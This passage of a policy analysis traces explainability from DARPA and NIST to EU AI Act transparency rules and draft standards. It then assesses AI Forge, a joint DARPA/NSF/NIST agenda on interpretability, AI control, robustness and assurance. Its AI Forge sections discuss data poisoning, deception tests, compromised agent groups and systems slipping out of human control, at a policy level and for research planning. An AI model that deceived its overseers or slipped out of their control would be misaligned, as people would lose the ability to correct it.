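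NIST's principle of knowledge limits is close to "stop and ask". In NIST's example, a system for identifying birds reports a problem instead of guessing when it gets a picture of an apple, or of a bird too blurry to name. The principle requires the system to detect such cases, whereas DARPA had left much of this work to users, who had to learn when the system was unreliable.

NIST drew directly on some of DARPA's work. The Florida psychology team had developed a scale for rating satisfaction with explanations, and Phillips and colleagues list it as one way to test whether an explanation is meaningful. They also review experiments on whether explanations help people complete tasks. But a system can satisfy all four principles without helping its users make better decisions.

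NIST set no test or passing score either, mainly because the science wasn't ready. Phillips and colleagues call measuring meaningfulness "an area of ongoing work", and they don't discuss how to evaluate knowledge limits because there was so little research on it. NIST later cited the four principles in its AI Risk Management Framework, which lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI but has no separate entry for knowledge limits.

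### Do explanations improve decisions?

Some of the experiments in NIST's review had already raised doubts. In one, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Explanations alone helped slightly, while showing people the machine's prediction helped much more.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. When the model was simple and its workings were visible, people were better at predicting its output but no better at following its advice when they should. They were also worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. When Phillips and colleagues summarize this experiment, they mention information overload only as a problem for people predicting the model's output. They leave out the finding about missed mistakes, which matters more for safety.

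In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested AI systems that were about as accurate as the people they advised. The AI's advice improved decisions, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues also found no effect on performance from adding explanations to AI advice.

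More recent research has had similar results. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. The same year, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested answers from a large language model on 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

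Explanations can still help when they make an answer easier to check. In a 2023 study, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help, and found that explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much less work. People can easily follow a highlighted path through a maze, but a loan officer can't use a list of the factors behind a credit score to check whether the applicant will repay. This probably explains why Turek reported that explanations helped with difficult tasks while other researchers found no benefit on average.

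### What European law requires

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, four months before DARPA's call, so European law didn't simply inherit the idea of explainable AI from DARPA. Under the GDPR, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The AI Act later added separate duties toward the organizations that use AI and the people it affects.

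Article 13 of the Act requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the users, such as an employer that buys a hiring tool. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) lists what the instructions must contain, including the system's capabilities and limitations, human oversight measures, hardware and maintenance needs, and how it keeps logs. VDE, a German engineering association that sells advice on the Act, calls this one of the most rigorous transparency frameworks in the world.

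Article 13 sets strict documentation requirements. The provider must describe the system's ability to give information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The provider of a hiring tool that produces only a score may have little to describe. Article 13 doesn't expressly require anyone to test whether recruiters understand the score, although a provider whose customers regularly misread it would have trouble arguing that the system was transparent enough.

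Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer whose decision, based on a high-risk system, significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must describe the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses such as hiring and credit but not critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

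A rejected job applicant would therefore go to the employer for an explanation, and the employer depends on the provider's instructions and the recruiter's account of what happened. Phillips and colleagues found that people's explanations of their own judgments are largely unreliable. The recruiter might sincerely name the applicant's lack of experience as the reason when the score had determined the decision.

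In a GDPR case in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice gave some idea of what "meaningful" could mean. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. This standard is practical, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the customer understood the explanation.

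### The draft transparency standard

The European standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. It covers "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market, according to its entry on StandICT.eu, a website about technology standards. If the European Commission cites the finished text, providers that follow it will benefit from a presumption of conformity.

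Transparency has moved between documents several times. A project page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, shows that drafters first put logging, transparency and human oversight into a single part, whose comment period closed in November 2024. In March 2026, transparency and human oversight were together in Part 3 (ISS, 2026). Transparency has since become Part 2, a number ISS had earlier recorded for a draft on accuracy and robustness. In the meantime, the Spanish AI agency AESIA offers companies a non-binding guide. It refers them to Part 1 for transparency, but Part 1 now covers only logging.

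Drafters have followed the Act in treating excessive trust as a human oversight problem. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. DIN's published table of contents for the oversight draft includes clauses on helping people interpret outputs, training material and "Testing for automation bias".

The testing clause could bring back a part of DARPA's approach that Article 13 leaves out. A good test would insert wrong recommendations into a recruiter's normal work and count how many the recruiter accepted, with and without explanations. But the heading also fits a weak test, in which the provider would only confirm that it had considered the problem, so the final wording will matter a lot.

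Companies can already use some international documents on AI transparency and explanation. *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025*, listed in iTeh Standards' catalogue (2025), classifies the kinds of information that make an AI system transparent. BSI, Britain's standards body, announced a framework in September 2025 for explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. Neither gives a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

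### What changed at each stage

| Stage | Definition of explainability | Measure | What was kept | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's XAI program | Users understand the system's reasons and limits and can predict its behavior | Experiments on understanding, performance and trust | Starting point | Part of the plan for common test problems |
| NSF calls | An open research topic; later, inspection of a model's internal logic | Chosen by each team | Interest in how models reach their outputs | Required experiments with users |
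| NIST's four principles | Reasons that are understandable and accurate, from a system that respects its limits | None prescribed | Understanding by the intended audience | Better decisions as a goal |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Mainly documentation | Information about limits and proper use | Experiments showing that users understand |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected people get a clear account of the AI's role and the decision | None prescribed | Explanations suited to the audience | Ability to predict the system's behavior |
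| Draft European standards | Transparency in one part, interpretation and automation bias in another | A clause on testing for automation bias | Concern about excessive trust | Unsettled until the final texts |

Tests with users disappeared because of how the law was drafted. DARPA's teams had already run such experiments on thousands of people, so legislators could have required a simple version. This is practical, because medical device manufacturers test, under European rules, whether the intended users can operate a device safely. Article 13 could have required evidence that users understand a system without specifying the experiment. There may have been good reasons to leave those details to a standard, since an experiment that suits a hiring tool won't suit a power grid.

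Tests for explanation accuracy and knowledge limits are missing because the science was not ready. In 2021 nobody had a reliable general way to check whether an explanation of a large neural network was true, so a legal requirement would have encouraged companies to supply convincing explanations that nobody could verify. The problem is still open enough that DARPA, NSF and NIST have made interpretability part of AI Forge.

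The European stages also extended explainability beyond the analysts and operators DARPA focused on. Article 86 gives people who never chose to use the system a right to an explanation.

One case can't show that safety priorities usually weaken in this way. Explainability is easy to trace because every institution used similar words for it, but a priority that disappeared completely could not be traced this way. Face recognition went differently, since NIST's comparison of error rates between demographic groups led to an international standard for measuring them. One likely reason is that the error rates cost less to measure. NIST could calculate them from photographs the government already had, while testing an explanation requires recruiting people and watching what they do with it.

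## AI Forge, a research agenda set jointly by DARPA, NSF and NIST

DARPA, NSF and NIST each used their own definitions and tests for explainability, but in 2026 they tried to write one research agenda together. Their joint program, AI Forge, is meant to fund university research on interpretability, AI control (keeping systems reliable and under human direction) and robustness against attack.

### From one sentence to fifteen challenges

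AI Forge began as a sentence in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which recommended that DARPA launch and lead a program, with help from CAISI and NSF, to advance these three subjects. The sentence didn't set a budget. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* points out that the plan recommends actions but doesn't order them.

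In January 2026 the agencies held a workshop to turn the three subjects into research problems. Eight frontier AI companies attended, along with chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies and other government officials. DARPA's program manager, Matthew Marge, calls the result a "consensus-driven technical roadmap" (Marge (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*). The planners also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan.

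DARPA published the *AI Forge* roadmap on June 1, 2026. It contains 15 challenges, five for each subject. It doesn't name the eight companies, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply chain risk in March, helped choose the problems.

On the same day, DARPA asked universities to describe what they could contribute. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gave each university three weeks to send one response, authorized by a senior official. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* describes how its research office gathered information from interested staff for a coordinated answer. DARPA asked each university to rank the three subjects by interest but did not ask for a fourth. Nearly 130 universities responded.

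### The first competition and the first revision

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competitions. GovSignals, which operates the program's website, describes the steps in *About AI Forge*. A university team submits a five-page abstract on one challenge. The program's Governing Council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, who get a 12-month subcontract and demonstrate their results to the council at the end.

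DARPA had suggested projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the limit in the first cycle was $1.5 million, not counting computing. NSF's largest grants for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had the same limit but lasted four years, so an AI Forge team could spend about four times as much per year.

The first cycle has closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. In autumn 2026, the program's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. The next schedule was still due on October 23.

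The agencies had promised to revise the challenges every six months. By autumn they had cut the list from 15 to nine and added a fourth subject, AI assurance, as GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows. Assurance means justifying continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. The agencies also moved the problem of checking AI-generated science from interpretability to assurance. Control of AI systems that run research and experiments by themselves became a separate challenge. In June it had been only one application of the work on limiting what agents can do.

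Frequent revision suits a field that changes this fast, but it is awkward for 12-month projects. If the schedule holds, the agencies will revise the list about twice during each project, so a team could finish work on a problem that the council no longer considers a priority. This may be especially difficult for doctoral students, who usually need several years to finish their degrees.

### Whose rules apply

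DARPA leads the Governing Council and NSF co-leads it. CAISI doesn't appear in Marge's chart of how the program is governed, although it helped guide the choice of challenges and the website lists it as a sponsor. Of the 13 government sponsors on the website, 11 are defense or intelligence organizations.

DARPA supplies the program manager and the format of short projects that end in a demonstration. NSF takes part mainly through its technology directorate, which aims to speed up important technologies and make the country more competitive. The directorate's head, Erwin Gianchandani, describes AI Forge as linking companies' advances with university research and problems raised by the intelligence community. The companies provide computing and credits for using their models, and advise the program through a scientific board. A second board represents national security agencies, which supply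 use cases.

The selection rules are much closer to DARPA's than to NSF's. There is a technical review, but the published steps don't include an NSF-style panel of outside researchers, and the council makes the selections in both rounds. University administrators also have unusual influence, because each university may submit only one abstract per cycle and a senior administrator has to endorse it. If a university has one group that studies the internal workings of models and another that studies poisoned training data, only one of them can compete, whereas both usually could in an ordinary NSF competition.

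The publication rules would suit NSF fairly well. All projects must qualify as fundamental research, a federal category for work whose results researchers ordinarily publish. Teams should also release what they produce under a permissive open-source license, so a hospital or a foreign university could use a tool the Pentagon paid for.

Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead an AI Forge project. Other researchers can join, but the government must approve them before the pitch phase.

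Access to models depends on the companies. The first cycle offered cloud services, and applicants had to estimate how many credits they would need. Model credits usually let researchers send prompts and read the answers, which is enough to test whether an agent asks before deleting a folder. They usually don't let researchers inspect the model's inner workings, so a team studying those may have to use an open model or persuade a company to grant more access.

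It's also unclear whether a team could publish an embarrassing finding about a model that a company had supplied for free. An open-source license on the team's software doesn't necessarily settle this, and the program's public answers to applicants don't address it.

### Comparison with NIST's seven characteristics

The table sorts the 15 original challenges by the NIST characteristic of trustworthy AI that each one mainly serves.

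| NIST characteristic | Number of challenges | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and resilient | 5 | Poisoned training data, attackers who adapt, compromised groups of agents, systems that keep learning in use, measures of robustness |
| Explainable and interpretable | 3 | Causes of a model's behavior, automated explanations, agents' plans |
| Safe | 3 | Models that defer when unsure, limits on agents, correction of running systems |
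| Valid and reliable | 2 | Tests that predict performance in use, checks on AI-generated science |
| Accountable and transparent | 2 | Failures that build up over many steps, records of a system's components |
| Privacy-enhanced | 0 | Partly covered by work on preventing leaks of sensitive data |
| Fair with harmful bias managed | 0 | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. The challenge on agents' plans, for instance, is also about accountability. But none of the 15 could reasonably go in the last row.

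The absence of fairness probably owes less to military purposes than to the White House, which had already named the three subjects and hadn't included it. The military also has reasons to care about fairness. One of the Pentagon's ethical principles, "equitable", requires staff to reduce unintended bias, and a face recognition system that produces far more false matches for one ethnic group would be a bad way to find a suspect. There is no public record that anyone at the workshop proposed fairness, so under the definitions used earlier, it never entered this agenda, and nobody can show that the participants rejected it.

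The agenda does only slightly more for privacy. The planners want to stop an agent from moving data between levels of classification, which protects the government's secrets. The same technique might keep a hospital's agent from leaking patient records, but it wouldn't stop an agency from collecting too much information about people.

The agenda also omits most harms to consumers, such as chatbots that flatter their users or harm children. This omission is reasonable for a defense program, but it matters more when NSF and NIST share the program.

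In other respects, AI Forge covers more than NIST's list. The planners want tests for deception, which NIST doesn't list separately among its seven characteristics. They also warn that automated explanations could be fluent but false and lead people to trust a system too much. DARPA's earlier explainability program had no separate measure for this risk.

One of AI Forge's control challenges calls for models that recognize the limits of their competence and seek human help when the stakes are high, including by "stopping to ask for guidance or clarification". The planners want strong evidence that models actually do this.

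By the definition used earlier, the behavior has entered the institution, but only barely. Teams have to respond to the behavior only if they choose that challenge, and the council then has to choose them. The revised agenda still covers steerability but puts more emphasis on changes in objectives and conditions.

### What "reliable" means in a mission

The AI Forge agenda defines AI control as building systems that reliably carry out "human intent", but several of its challenges use "operator intent" instead. The difference is small when an agent tidies someone's files, because the operator is usually also the person a mistake would harm. It matters more in military and intelligence missions, where mistakes often harm someone other than the operator.

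Suppose an intelligence analyst tells an agent to list everyone who attended a protest. If the agent misunderstands and lists people from the wrong protest, it has departed from the operator's intent, and AI Forge's research could help prevent that. Refusing because the list looks illegal also departs from the operator's intent, so a method for correcting deviations could correct the refusal too, unless researchers write legal limits into their definition of success. The challenges don't call for such limits, though a team could add them.

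Many civilian safety researchers would still find the technical problems in AI Forge familiar. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, asks why training leaves models with goals that fail in new situations or under pressure. AI Forge includes nearly the same question in its challenge on steerability. Both agendas also call for better evaluations, because today's tests often fail to predict how a model will behave in use.

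The two documents differ more in their starting points. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites safety incidents that affect millions of users. DARPA opens its report with the military's need for systems that act faster than traditional human oversight allows. Starting from incidents among users leaves room to ask whether a system should act that fast, while the AI Forge planners treat speed as a requirement and look for ways to make it safer, preferably without slowing the mission.

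The clearest case is continual learning, in which a system keeps changing as it receives new data. An enemy could corrupt such a system through that data. The planners nevertheless hold that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and ask researchers to address the risks. A team could get funding to make continual learning safer, but probably not to study whether the military should avoid it.

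### Neglected problems and military priorities

Marge's main argument for AI Forge is that the market won't solve these problems by itself. Companies compete on speed and usefulness, while universities can take on a wider range of questions but lack computing power and access to the best models. A program that brings the two together could support experiments that neither would do alone.

This is convincing for some of the challenges. Few customers will pay for an agent that can work safely across several levels of military classification. It's less convincing for interpretability and agent security, since leading AI companies have their own teams for both and sell agents to customers who worry about them. The companies at the workshop also had an incentive to nominate problems they wanted solved at public expense. DARPA's program page promotes *AI Forge* to companies as a way to use top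 university talent, gain credibility in national security and help shape the "verification infrastructure" for future AI. The companies are getting a good deal, though that doesn't make the research less useful.

Some people who worry about advanced AI welcomed the program. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls its work with academia and industry crucial for getting alignment research into government and military systems. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, welcomed the original recommendation in the institute's review of the Action Plan, but wrote that the program should also take up topics neglected by industry, such as interactions between many agents. The planners included a challenge on groups of agents, but it concerns an enemy taking over some of them. Agents that nobody has attacked can also cause harm together,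 for example by copying one another's mistakes.

The strongest criticism is that published accounts of the workshop list participants from companies and government, but none from universities, civil liberties groups or the public. University researchers can propose solutions to the challenges, but they had no documented part in choosing the first 15. NSF normally gives them more freedom, even in a call on a narrow topic.

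Marge's slides, with columns headed "The Good", "The Bad" and "The Remedy", closely resemble the "one small problem" format described by Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, who are critics of military funding. The open-source rule answers part of their concern because civilians can use the results, but the Pentagon can use them too, so the rule doesn't help a researcher who objects to making weapons more reliable.

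O'Brien and his colleague Oliver Guest had a different worry about the Action Plan, that its emphasis on beating China downplayed the danger of powerful AI systems outside any human's control, which would threaten both countries. AI Forge's research on control addresses part of this. But O'Brien and Guest also suggested that the United States and China might agree to preserve features that make today's systems easier to control, such as reasoning written in human language. AI Forge could produce evidence for such an agreement, though its stated aims include American dominance in AI and none of its challenges is about working with China.

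Another colleague, Jenny Marron, warned that agencies with fewer staff and less money would have to make tradeoffs in carrying out the plan. NSF and CAISI are both short of staff and money, which may give DARPA even more influence than its formal role as lead suggests.

AI Forge probably didn't take money directly from NSF's earlier safety program, which had accepted its last proposals more than two years before. It offers academics resources they would struggle to get elsewhere. But a researcher who studies fairness can't rely on NSF for funding instead, because NSF began ending awards on diversity, equity and inclusion in 2025. She could recast her project as a study of robustness and apply to AI Forge, but only if her university chose her abstract over those of its other researchers.
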